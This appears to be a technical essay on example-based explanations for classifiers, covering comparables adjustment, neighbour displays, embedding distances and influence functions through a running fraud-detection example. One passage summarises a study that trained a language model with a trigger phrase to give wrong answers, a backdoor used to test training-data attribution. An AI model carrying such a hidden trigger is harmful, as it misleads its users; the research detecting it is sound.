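Even with a percentile, the analyst may wonder whether a difference between two cases matters. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) gives the example of a journal that a classifier rates B. Its manager sees a similar journal that is also rated B, and may ask whether the difference between the two is large enough to justify an A. Hüllermeier proposes explaining the rating with three journals instead of one. Suppose two journals are alike except that one publishes 100 more articles a year, and that one is rated A while the other is rated B. If another journal rated A also publishes 100 more articles a year than the manager's journal and is otherwise like it, the manager can see that 100 articles may make the difference. Hüllermeier illustrates the idea with data on 172 mathematics journals but does not test it on users.

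Property appraisers handle differences more directly, by adjusting the sale price of each similar house, called a comparable, for the ways it differs from the house they are valuing. Comparables XAI, a method by Zhang and colleagues, does this with adjustments taken from a model's predictions.

In their example, the house to be valued has 910 square feet of living area and is 2.34 miles from downtown. The first comparable sold for $600,000. The method changes its attributes one at a time until they match:

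| Change to the comparable | Effect on price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $600,000 |
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

(The amounts are rounded.) A second comparable sold for $710,000 and comes to $662,300 after adjustment. The final estimate is a weighted average:

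estimate = (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂) / (s₁ + s₂)

where s is a comparable's similarity to the house and p is its price. With similarities of 46% and 54%, the average is $659,400 before adjustment and $620,200 after it.

The simpler version of the method, linear adjustment, fits a straight-line model to the predictions around each comparable, so every extra square foot is worth the same amount. The table shows the more complex version, trace adjustment, which follows the model's predictions through a series of imaginary houses between the comparable and the target. The software chooses these houses by minimising the sum of five penalties, which are for departing from the model's predictions, changing many attributes in one step, changing an attribute more than once, reversing direction, and taking steps of uneven size. Strengthening any of the last four penalties made the trace less faithful to the model.

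In the example, moving the house 0.05 miles, or about 80 metres, adds $44,800 to its price. An appraiser would surely question that, and might never have noticed it in an unadjusted list. But the trace also departs considerably from the model. If the steps followed the model exactly, they would add up to the difference between its predictions for the two houses. For the first comparable, that difference is −$49,800, but the steps add up to about −$29,000. For the second, it is −$125,400, but the steps add up to about −$48,000.

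In tests without users, trace adjustment had the lowest error for house prices and stayed closest to the model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues also ran an exploratory study with 25 university students, who thought aloud while estimating house prices, salaries or energy use. Those who saw unadjusted comparables sometimes relied on only the closest one or two. Some found the full trace overwhelming, but they typically kept it collapsed and liked being able to open it.

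The main study had 330 online participants. Each saw one of four displays: comparables alone, comparables with a linear regression fitted to them, linear adjustments or trace adjustments. Participants estimated house prices or salaries from one to four comparables, giving a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. People with trace adjustments had smaller errors (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008) than people with the other displays, which did not differ reliably from one another. Errors fell when the number of comparables went from one to two, and rose when it went from three to four. Participants did not rate trace adjustments as significantly more helpful or easier to use, so a bank that chose a display based on its analysts' preferences might miss the benefit.

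The researchers also interviewed five property professionals, who averaged six years' experience in valuation. They liked seeing one attribute change at a time but wanted the imaginary houses clearly marked as hypothetical. One pointed out that these houses have no real market price, so basing further steps on them might add uncertainty.

Comparables XAI predicts amounts, and its user studies did not include classification. Zhang and colleagues suggest adapting it by adjusting the probability of a class instead of a price. For the bank, this would mean starting from a neighbour's score. Payment E scored 0.15, and a trace from E to the new payment might look like this:

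| Change to payment E | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Earlier payments to this shop from 4 to 0 | 0.27 |
| Shop's country from home to abroad | 0.58 |
| Time from 21:50 to 03:10 | 0.71 |
| Amount from €390 to €900 | 0.82 |

The analyst would learn that the foreign shop accounts for the largest rise along this path. Changing the fields in a different order could give different amounts, because the effect of one field may depend on another.

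The bank can adjust the neighbours' scores to explain how the classifier responds to differences, but it should show their outcomes unadjusted. A sale price of $600,000 is still a sensible price after adding or subtracting $30,000, but a payment either was fraud or wasn't. If the bank recorded fraud as 1 and adjusted it like a price, an old fraud that scored 0.50 would become 1 + (0.82 − 0.50) = 1.32, which can't be a probability.

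### Letting the analyst change the case

The analyst may want to try a change that the software did not choose. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) presents an interface for this and tests it on classifying heartbeats from electrocardiograms. The neural network sorted each beat into one of four types. It was 98.3% accurate overall, but only about 70% accurate on each of the two rarest types.

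The interface found the 50 training examples closest to a new beat in the network's last hidden layer. A bar chart counted their labels, and a row of coloured dots showed them in order of similarity. Selecting some of the dots overlaid their waveforms, which looked almost like a single line if the neighbours were consistent and like a tangle if they weren't. Users could amplify, dampen, stretch or compress all or part of the beat with the editor. A new row then showed the neighbours of the edited beat, with lines linking any that had also been neighbours before the change.

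Eleven physicians and three medical students used three versions of the interface. One showed no neighbours, only the predicted type, its probability and highlighted segments of the beat that mattered to the prediction. Another showed neighbours. Half the participants could not be compared with the other half, because everyone used every version; the order of these two was random, and the version with neighbours and the editor always came last. Each version had 12 beats, four of them with wrong predictions. The table shows how often participants agreed with the prediction:

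| | Highlighted segments | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Prediction wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With highlighted segments, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with correct ones. Seven leaned towards the right answer and then convinced themselves otherwise. With neighbours, participants were more inclined to hesitate when the prediction was wrong, often asking for more information about the patient. These results are encouraging for neighbours, but they come from few people and only four wrong predictions per version. The versions also made their predictions differently, since the neighbour displays used the most common label among the 50 neighbours.

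The editor did not improve these figures. Ten participants used it to test ideas about the model, and some became more confident when they got the result they expected. One physician guessed that the model had classified a beat as abnormal because the beat was narrow. When the physician stretched the beat, its neighbours became more normal. This is good evidence that width affects the model's output, but weaker evidence that the beat was abnormal.

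Some participants did not know what to try. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) describes a more limited editor for bird photographs, in which the user selects a different attribute and the picture changes to match. A bank could likewise offer a few realistic changes, such as a domestic shop or a smaller amount. The interface should label the edited payment "hypothetical", since nobody knows how it would have turned out.

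The study also showed that users need to know what the case base contains. One rare type of heartbeat made up only 2.7% of the training data, so there were often too few similar beats to fill the list. Participants noticed the poor matches but did not think of this explanation until the researchers told them. Some nearly identical beats had different labels, perhaps because the people who labelled them had also seen the beats before and after. Similarly, if an investigator clears a payment after phoning the customer, the next analyst may not understand why it was labelled differently from a nearly identical fraud. The bank's screen should therefore show how many frauds the case base contains and, where possible, why investigators cleared a payment.

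### Highlighting the parts that match

Software can mark matching fields in a table directly, but in a photograph it first has to find the matching parts. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, start with the region of the new image that was most important to the classifier. They then search the 50 training images nearest to the new image for the region with the most similar internal representation, considering only regions that were also important to the classifier. The screen shows both images with a box around each region. In one example, the classifier had mistaken a zebra for a fence, and the boxes marked blue background and grass in both images, which suggested that the classifier had learned to associate those backgrounds with fences.

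In a test of the boxes, 163 people each saw 24 wrong classifications, half with boxes and half without, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the label was correct. The boxes made a difference only for some ambiguous images in one of the two sets, where they raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04 (one-tailed p = 0.036). One such image was a pie decorated with lemons, which the classifier had labelled "lemon".

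Kenny and colleagues consider this an improvement in people's sense of how correct the classifier was, since the label was partly defensible. It could equally be a warning, because the boxes made wrong answers look more correct. The evidence is weak either way because the researchers picked out the ambiguous images only after seeing the ratings.

In another experiment, highlighting made people more sceptical. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen built two classifiers that compare images patch by patch (*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, 2022). They showed participants the predicted label and up to five neighbours with that label, with five pairs of matching patches either marked or unmarked. About 60 people used each display, and half the predictions were wrong. On bird species, the marks raised people's accuracy from 65.7% to 69.7% with one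 classifier and from 64.1% to 67.6% with the other. On everyday objects, they made no significant difference.

On the bird images, people who saw marked patches had an accuracy of 69.7% and rejected 53% of their classifier's wrong predictions. People who saw no explanation rejected 41%, and people who saw ordinary nearest neighbours rejected 33%, although these groups judged different classifiers. People who saw marked patches also accepted about 85% of correct predictions, compared with 90% for people who saw no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that marks on irrelevant background made people doubtful.

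That may explain why the two experiments differ. A single box around the best match looks like an argument for the prediction, while five marks can also show poor matches. A fraud screen that highlighted only what the new payment and A have in common would be more like the single box. The screen should mark differences at least as clearly as matches, for both frauds and legitimate payments.

### Why a flat map misleads

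The fraud dashboard in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* shows neighbours as dots on a two-dimensional plot. It uses multidimensional scaling to place the dots so that the distances between them match the distances between cases as closely as possible. The match can only be rough. Suppose four payments are all 1 unit apart. Three fit on a flat page as the corners of a triangle, but the fourth would have to sit above the page. Drawing the four as a square with sides of 1 makes two of the six distances 1.41, so two pairs look less similar than they are.

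Another popular method, t-SNE, is designed to keep each point's neighbours close, but not to preserve distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that the same plot can come from strongly separated groups or from barely separated ones, because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. For example, if payments are 1 apart within a group and 2 apart between groups, adding 100 to each squared distance gives distances of about 10.05 and 10.20. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can produce the same plot.

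Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. On a fraud screen, this would hide the payments for which the case base has no good match. Bergam and colleagues also cite a result by Snoeck and others that any method limited to a small, fixed number of dimensions will misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all datasets.

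*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that people commonly interpreted the distances between clusters in these plots even when the method did not preserve them. *t-viSNE* (2020) provides a chart for checking the distances in the plot against the original ones. The chart is useful for the team that builds the screen, but checking it is too much to ask of an analyst with a queue of alerts.

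The bank can avoid the problem by plotting the neighbours along a single line, with the new payment at zero and A to E at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. This shows every distance from the new payment exactly, though not the distances between neighbours. Suresh and colleagues tried spacing their dots by distance but found that the dots overlapped and the distances meant little to users. They settled on equal spacing in order of similarity, which makes five distant neighbours look the same as five close ones. The bank can keep the true spacing because it shows only five payments, with a percentile beside them.

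### Wording for the fraud example

The text on the screen can undo a careful display if it claims too much. For the new payment, the bank could write:

> This payment has a fraud score of 0.82. Of the 75 most similar past payments, 30 (40%) were fraud, on 22 different cards. Usually, 25% of alerts are fraud. Two of the 5 most similar payments, shown below, were fraud, including the closest, A. For 62% of past alerts, the closest match was less similar than A is to this payment. B also had a high score (0.79), but investigators cleared it. Unlike this customer, B's customer had bought from the shop before. "Similar" means close together in the classifier's internal representation. This list does not show why the classifier gave the score.

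If the bank compares the records instead of embeddings, it should change the definition of "similar" to name the fields it uses. The sentence about B's customer reports a difference without suggesting that it is why investigators cleared the payment. Some shorter wordings would be misleading:

| Misleading wording | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Flagged because it resembles a known fraud" | A search for neighbours can't establish the cause | "The most similar past payment was fraud" |
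| "90% similar to a known fraud" | The number has no clear scale, and looks like a 90% chance of fraud | "A closer match than 62% of past alerts had" |
| "Similar payments were fraud" | It leaves out B, D and E | "2 of the 5 most similar payments were fraud" |
| "40% chance of fraud" | The 75 payments are not a random sample of payments exactly like this one | "30 of the 75 most similar payments were fraud" |

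The software should also tell the analyst when an alert has no close neighbours. If 97% of past alerts had a closer match, the screen could open with "No close match found. The payments below may not be comparable." If investigators have not yet looked at a neighbour, the software should label it "not investigated" rather than "legitimate".

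## What similarity weights show about the classifier's reasoning

The proposed wording for the bank's screen ends with a warning that the list does not show why the classifier gave its score. That warning would be too strong for a classifier that predicted by a weighted vote over those five payments, because the weights would be the whole calculation. Chen and Shah describe the neighbours in such a method as the training points that drive the prediction. They also recommend looking at the neighbours of misclassified validation cases, which often give clues to a better distance measure.

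### When the weights are the calculation

Even then, the weights don't show which fields make two payments similar. Payment A has 43% of the weight because it is at a distance of 0.2 from the new payment, but the two could be close in amount, in time or in some field that doesn't matter to the analyst. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) argues that a classifier of this kind is only as interpretable as its individual cases and their features, which may be too complex to take in when there are hundreds of features. It studies two kinds of explanation that identify the relevant fields. An abductive explanation is a small set of field values from the query (here, the new payment) that is enough to justify the prediction. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the query that would alter the prediction.

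If the distance compares records, the bank can also split it by field. Suppose the classifier simply predicts the label of the nearest payment. A wins over B because its squared distance is smaller, and a squared Euclidean distance is a sum over fields:

| Field | Squared difference from A | Squared difference from B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| Time | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
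| Earlier payments to this shop | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| All other fields | 0.035 | 0.023 | −0.012 |
| Total | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.120 |

Half of A's advantage comes from the number of earlier payments to the shop. The weights would still be 43% and 21% if the whole advantage came from the time of day. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to any number of neighbours by rewriting a k-nearest-neighbour classifier as a three-layer network that makes the same decisions. The first layer compares pairs of neighbours from opposite classes, and the method uses this structure to work out how much each field contributed.

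If the distance compares embeddings, A's advantage is split among the embedding's entries, which have no names. An analyst who learned that the 17th entry accounted for half of that advantage still wouldn't know which fields mattered. The bank would also need an explanation of how the network turns fields into embeddings.

### Same neighbours, opposite predictions

An ordinary network's output layer multiplies the last hidden layer's numbers by a set of weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score, without a vote among neighbours. A search for neighbours in the last hidden layer compares examples just before this step.

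To see what the search misses, suppose the embedding consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the output layer computes

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−4h₁))

Suppose another bank copies the network but reverses the sign of the output weight, so that its score is 1 / (1 + exp(4h₁)). The two classifiers still share an embedding.

| Payment | h₁ | h₂ | Distance from new payment | Score | Score with output layer reversed |
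|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.38 | 0.00 | | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| A (fraud) | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| B (legitimate) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| C (fraud) | 0.43 | −0.50 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| D (legitimate) | −0.21 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| E (legitimate) | −0.43 | −0.58 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Analysts at both banks would see payments A to E with the same distances, weights and labels, and the inverse-distance vote for fraud would be 0.60 at both. Because the lists are identical, they can't explain why one classifier flags the new payment and the other clears it. They do show that, at both banks, the network represents A as closer to the new payment than E.

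Two output layers can disagree even when both are sensible, unlike the reversed one, which nobody would deploy because training fits the output layer to the labels. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to tell landbirds from waterbirds in pictures with a land or water background. The background matched the bird in about 95% of the training pictures, and the rarest of the four combinations had only 56 pictures out of 4,795. The ordinary network was 98.1% accurate overall but only 74.9% on its worst combination. Kirichenko and colleagues then froze the embedding and trained a new output layer on a small set with equal numbers of each combination. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%. In a similar test on hair colour in celebrity photographs, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

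Kirichenko and colleagues did not look at neighbours, but their method left the embedding unchanged. A search of the same case base would therefore return the same neighbours before and after retraining, even for pictures whose prediction went from wrong to right. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, later concluded that such gains come mainly from better balance in the data used for retraining. That changes the explanation of why the new output layer is better, but the neighbours still can't reflect the improvement.

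Hill and colleagues also tested for neural collapse, in which training draws all the examples of a class towards a single point in the embedding. If collapse were complete, a trained output layer would rarely predict a different class from the neighbours. They found no sign of collapse after a normal amount of training on four standard datasets.

Another problem in the table is that h₂ accounts for nearly all the distance to B and C, even though the output layer gives it a weight of zero. By h₁ alone, B and C would be 0.05 from the new payment and A would be 0.20 away, so A would no longer be the closest match. Something like this happens in real networks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) repeated the retraining and found that 65% of the new output weights were zero for the bird pictures and 96% for a set of skin images. Ordinary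 output layers probably have fewer zeros, because the retraining method includes a penalty that encourages zero weights.

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) addresses this problem by multiplying each number in the embedding by its output weight for the predicted class before measuring distance. Cases that are close by this measure must have similar scores, because the network calculates the score from the sum of these products. In the example, B and C would become the nearest payments, with scores of 0.79 and 0.85. These neighbours better reflect what the classifier treats as alike. But the reversed classifier would still return the same neighbours, because changing the sign of every product leaves the distances unchanged. The analyst has to see the neighbours' scores to know which way the classifier decides such cases.

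### Same predictions, different neighbours

The argument also works in the other direction, since two networks can make identical predictions and have different neighbours. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, starts from a simple identity. If h is the embedding, W is the matrix of output weights and D is any invertible matrix, then

(W D⁻¹)(D h) = W h

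One can therefore stretch or skew the embedding with D and undo the change in the output layer without changing any prediction. In the example, dividing every h₂ by four needs no correction, because the output layer doesn't use h₂. The distances to A, B and C become 0.20, 0.11 and 0.13. The analyst would see a cleared payment at the top of the list instead of a fraud, and the inverse-distance vote would fall from 0.60 to 0.51, although every score would stay the same.

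Cain applied such transformations to two small trained networks, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs. Predictions did not change, but on average each case kept about 8.4 of its 10 nearest neighbours. With a transformation that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the single nearest neighbour changed in about 37% of cases. Cain chose these distortions, so the figures show what is possible rather than how much real networks differ.

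Separately trained networks can also have different embeddings. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can give almost the same probabilities even though no linear transformation aligns their embeddings. They found substantial differences in the embeddings of image classifiers with similar accuracy, although wider networks had more similar embeddings in tests on artificial data. The proof requires more classes than the embedding has dimensions, so it doesn't cover a typical fraud classifier, which has only two classes. But a two-class score depends on a single direction in the embedding, and training can arrange the other directions in many ways without changing the score. When the bank retrains its classifier, an old alert may therefore get nearly the same score but a noticeably different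 list of similar training examples.

The bank has only one network, and A is the nearest payment in it. This is enough to support a claim about how the network represents the payments, but not about how it decides, because another network can make the same decision in every case and have a different nearest payment.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) showed that the cosines between learned embeddings can be arbitrary even when training fully determines their dot products. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes this to a mismatch between the distance and the training objective. It argues that a distance is meaningful if the objective rules out the transformations that would change it, for example by forcing every embedding to have the same length. Classifiers trained to predict by weighted vote meet this standard, because stretching the embedding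 would change the distances and therefore the predictions.

For ordinary networks, Cain suggests whitening, which rescales the embedding so that it varies equally in every direction. Equivalent networks then have the same distances, but those distances don't reflect the output layer. Whitening the two-number embedding would give h₂ the same importance as h₁, even though h₂ has no effect on the score.

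### A similarity score as an imaginary training step

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show precisely what a similarity score can and can't say about a training example's effect. Their derivation starts with an output layer that computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the embedding of case x, w is the list of output weights and f(x) is the output before its conversion into a probability. Let q be the query case and xₖ a training example. Now imagine one extra training step that has nothing to do with the label and simply tries to raise the output for xₖ. Its loss is −f(xₖ), and the gradient of that loss with respect to w is −φ(xₖ). A step of size η against the gradient gives the new weights

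w′ = w + η φ(xₖ)

The query's output therefore changes by

w′ · φ(q) − w · φ(q) = η φ(q) · φ(xₖ)

This is the dot product of the two embeddings, multiplied by a constant shared by all training examples. The result is exact because f is linear in w. Ranking examples by dot product therefore ranks them correctly by effect, but the effect is that of an artificial update that no one would use to train a classifier. The update uses neither the example's label nor the classifier's training loss.

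An ordinary training step includes both. If pₖ is the classifier's score for the example, and yₖ is 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment, a step on the output layer with the usual loss changes the query's output by

−η (pₖ − yₖ) φ(q) · φ(xₖ)

With the embeddings from the earlier table and η set to 1, the two updates have these effects on the new payment's output:

| Training example | Its score | Artificial step (dot product) | Ordinary step |
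|---|---|---|---|
| A (fraud) | 0.91 | +0.220 | +0.020 |
| B (legitimate) | 0.79 | +0.125 | −0.099 |
| C (fraud) | 0.85 | +0.163 | +0.025 |
| D (legitimate) | 0.30 | −0.080 | +0.024 |
| E (legitimate) | 0.15 | −0.163 | +0.025 |

An ordinary training step on B would lower the classifier's output, even though B's positive dot product makes it appear to support the fraud alert. The decrease would be about five times as large as the increase from a step on A, because the classifier is badly wrong about B and nearly right about A. Steps on D and E would raise the output, even though their dot products are negative.

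Li and colleagues write the general gradient-based score, to a first approximation, as

−η s_B(q) K(q, xₖ) s_ℓ(xₖ)

The training signal s_ℓ(xₖ) is how fast the example's loss changes with its output, which is pₖ − yₖ in the bank's case. The behaviour signal s_B(q) is how fast the behaviour to be explained changes with the query's output. It equals 1 here because the behaviour is the output itself. K measures how much a parameter change that alters one case's output also alters the other's. With several outputs, the signals are vectors and K is a matrix. Feature similarity keeps only K, and only for the output layer's weights. Gradient-based scores include both signals and can also cover the parameters of earlier layers.

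The derivation applies to dot products, and to rankings by cosine or Euclidean distance only if all the embeddings have the same length. This restriction matters because the last-layer dot product was among the measures that failed the model randomization test.

To find out how much the missing signals matter, Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to a fifth of 45,000 training photographs, then ranked the photographs by their estimated harm to predictions on a separate, correctly labelled set. A random ranking scored 0.198, representation similarity scored 0.216, and the best gradient-based method scored 0.602. In a follow-up test, adding the training signal to representation similarity raised its score from 0.218 to 0.337. For a language model fine-tuned on science questions, a tenth of which had wrong answers, adding both signals raised the score from 0.100 to 0.984, although the score reached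 only 0.320 with embeddings from the last layer.

Another of their tests is closer to the bank's situation. They trained a language model to give wrong answers when a trigger phrase appeared in one context, and included harmless examples where the same phrase appeared in another context with correct answers. Representation similarity found many of the harmful examples, although its success varied widely between runs. It also selected the harmless ones about twice as often as random choice did. Those examples resembled the query but had pushed the model toward correct answers, much as B would push the bank's classifier toward clearing the new payment.

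This is a reason not to read a large weight as a sign that the example pushed the classifier towards its prediction, but it is no objection to a list presented only as a set of similar examples.

### What the builders of Steerling-8B claim

Madsen and colleagues make this distinction for their own language model, Steerling-8B. For each word it generates, the model's output is an exact sum of contributions from concepts with human-readable names, concepts without names, and a remainder. The retrieval of similar training text has no such link to the prediction. Madsen and colleagues state that it "does not derive its scores from the model's own computation", and they claim only similarity in the model's own representation.

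The system Madsen and colleagues built falls somewhat short of even that claim. It cuts the model's output into chunks and averages the internal representation over each chunk, which gives a list of 4,096 numbers. A small network with about 15 million parameters converts this list into 1,024 numbers, which the software uses to find the closest of roughly 11 billion stored chunks of training text. A different model produced the embeddings of the stored chunks, so they fail Madsen and colleagues' own condition that the retrieval encoder should also feed the prediction. They explain the conversion and call retrieval a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account".

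They report that the search works well, but their test covers only part of the system. When they used 1,000 stored chunks as queries, the search returned the chunk itself among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the index did little damage, but not that the small network preserves Steerling's own neighbours. To check that, one could run a few million chunks of training text through Steerling and compare the two sets of neighbours. A bank has an easier task, because it can embed its stored payments with the classifier that produces the scores.

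### Dodge's objection

Dodge objects that a list of neighbours implies comparisons most classifiers never make, so a narrower label would not satisfy him. He calls an explanation sound if it contains nothing but the truth, and complete if it contains the whole truth. By these definitions, the weights of a genuine weighted-vote classifier are sound but incomplete, because they leave out the fields. If he is right that lists for other classifiers are unsound, few lists of neighbours would be acceptable. In a 2021 survey of competitors on the data-science site Kaggle, nearest-neighbour methods were too rare to have their own category, and the "other" category had only 3.3%.

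His strongest argument is geometric. An explanation can draw on the query case, the training data and the decision boundary, but a list of neighbours leaves out the boundary. Two payments at the same distance from the query can therefore fall on opposite sides of it. Payment B is 0.4 from the new payment and scores 0.79. A payment with an embedding of (−0.02, 0) would also be 0.4 away, but it would score 0.48, below a threshold of 0.5. The reversed output layer is an extreme version of this problem, because it swaps the two sides of the boundary without moving it.

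Built-in designs answer Dodge by making the comparisons that the list implies, and the weighted-vote classifiers described earlier do so at little cost in accuracy. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, extend the approach to language models with a design called PRISM. It compares the final hidden state z with a bank of learned vectors, called prototypes, and keeps the few with the highest cosine similarity. The outputs for all possible next words are then

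W z = W r + Σᵢ aᵢ (W pᵢ)

where pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is its similarity to z, W is the output layer and r is whatever the weighted prototypes leave unexplained. Each prototype's contribution includes W, so reversing the output layer would reverse the contributions too. In tests with up to 1.6 billion parameters, PRISM's average accuracy on standard tasks was at worst 2.5 percentage points below that of comparable ordinary models.

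The sum is exact only because r is defined as the remainder, so it would balance for any set of vectors, even random ones. The size of r matters more than the exactness of the sum, which is why PRISM's training penalises a large remainder. The prototypes are more like cluster centres than training examples, though training keeps them close to real text. To show an analyst actual examples, someone has to look up the text nearest to each prototype, and that text has no term of its own in the sum. Dodge's objection therefore still applies to the examples the analyst sees, but not to the prototypes.

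Checking the vote against the classifier's scores is a weaker reply. It would immediately expose a reversed output layer, but it might not distinguish between two sensible ones. The original and retrained output layers for the bird pictures were right 98.1% and 94.2% of the time, so they must have agreed on at least 92.3% of pictures. A vote that closely matched one would therefore match the other fairly well, even though the original depended much more on the background. The bank would learn more from measuring agreement separately for payments where it suspects a shortcut, such as ordinary purchases by customers travelling abroad, than from an overall figure.

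Dodge accepts that neighbours describe a decision and can provide important context, but he objects to people treating them as a justification. The best reply is to make a narrower claim, about the classifier's representation. Such a claim doesn't imply that the classifier compares cases, so it can be sound, provided the bank limits it to one version of the classifier and one stated distance.

A claim about outcomes doesn't involve the classifier, but Dodge also objects that distance becomes less meaningful as the records leave out more of what matters. In his example, an insurer records customers' driving history but not their appetite for risk, so two customers with similar records may be quite different drivers. The bank can test how serious this problem is for payments by checking whether payments with more fraudulent neighbours are more often fraudulent themselves.

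For questions about the classifier, Dodge recommends explanations that involve the boundary, such as a list of changes that would reverse the prediction. The bank could add a line like "If the shop had been in the customer's home country, the score would have been 0.46." Anyone can check this by running the classifier on the altered payment. The line doesn't show the analyst how similar payments turned out, so the bank should keep the neighbours as well.

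## Why the nearest examples need not be the causes

An analyst could draw three causal conclusions from the bank's list of five similar payments. The first is that those payments caused the classifier to score the new payment 0.82. The second is that what they visibly have in common, such as a foreign shop at night, caused the score. The third, and most practical, is that an action that worked after similar payments, such as blocking the card, would also work here. Any of these could be true, but similarity alone doesn't establish them, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

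### Measuring the effect of a training example

To find out directly whether payment A raised the score, the bank would train the classifier again without A. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, define the leave-one-out influence of a training example m on a query q as

τ(q, m) = f(q, θ₋ₘ) − f(q, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters after training on all the data, θ₋ₘ for the parameters after training without m, and f for the quantity of interest, such as the score. If training without A lowered the new payment's score from 0.82 to 0.79, the result would be −0.03, meaning A had raised the score.

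Influence functions estimate the change without retraining. Suppose example m has a weight of 1 + ε in the training loss, so that ε = 0 is the original training and ε = −1 removes the example. As ε changes, the best parameters change too, and calculus gives their rate of change at ε = 0. Following that rate in a straight line to ε = −1 gives

θ₋ₘ − θ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ g(m)

where N is the number of training examples, g(m) is the gradient of m's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by the rate at which f changes with the parameters gives the estimated influence:

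τ(q, m) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(m)

A crude classifier shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose it gives every payment the same score, θ, and training picks the θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment. If the training examples are A to E, the best θ is the share of fraud, 0.40. H is 1 and A's gradient is 0.40 − 1 = −0.60, so the estimated effect of removing A is −0.60/5 = −0.12. The true effect is 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15, because one of the remaining four payments is fraud. With 1,000 examples, the estimate would be within 0.1% of the true effect.

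According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), the derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex at the solution, so there is a single best set of parameters, and that training has reached it. A neural network's loss is not convex, and training often stops early, so H can have negative eigenvalues, which make the formula unreliable. The usual fix is to replace H with an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. This makes the calculation stable but moves the estimate further from the effect of retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of how language models learn grammar, points out that the estimate instead approximates the proximal Bregman response, which is roughly what would happen if someone adjusted the finished network to fit one example less well while keeping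 its other predictions nearly the same.

### An exact case

A classifier with a single input field is simple enough to retrain by hand. Suppose the training set has legitimate payments at 0, 1 and 2 and frauds at 6, 8 and 9. A maximum-margin classifier puts the boundary as far as possible from the closest examples on either side. Those are the legitimate payment at 2 and the fraud at 6, so the boundary is at 4. The score is

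score(x) = (x − 4) / 2

which is −1 at the closest legitimate payment and +1 at the closest fraud. (It is not a probability, and any positive score means fraud.) A new payment at 8.1 scores 2.05. The table shows what happens to that score after removing one training example and retraining.

| Example removed | Distance from new payment | New boundary | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud at 8 | 0.1 | 4 | 2.05 |
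| Fraud at 9 | 0.9 | 4 | 2.05 |
| Fraud at 6 | 2.1 | 5 | 1.03 |
| Legitimate at 2 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 1.84 |
| Legitimate at 1 | 7.1 | 4 | 2.05 |
| Legitimate at 0 | 8.1 | 4 | 2.05 |

The nearest neighbour, the fraud at 8, has no influence on this classifier's score. Removing the fraud at 6 halves the score, and even a legitimate payment 61 times as far away as the nearest neighbour has some effect. The fraud at 8 would still be an excellent example to show the analyst of a similar case that turned out to be fraud.

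How much the nearest example influences a prediction depends on the type of classifier. In a weighted vote, the nearest example has the largest weight and usually a large influence. It may have less influence in a network trained with the usual loss, because every example affects the parameters, but those the network already classifies confidently affect them only weakly.

### Examples that stand in for one another

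Suppose the training set had a second fraud at 6. Removing either one would leave the score at 2.05, and removing both would lower it to 1.03. Each would have a leave-one-out influence of zero, although together they account for half the score. The bank's data will contain many groups like this, such as the frauds on a single stolen card.

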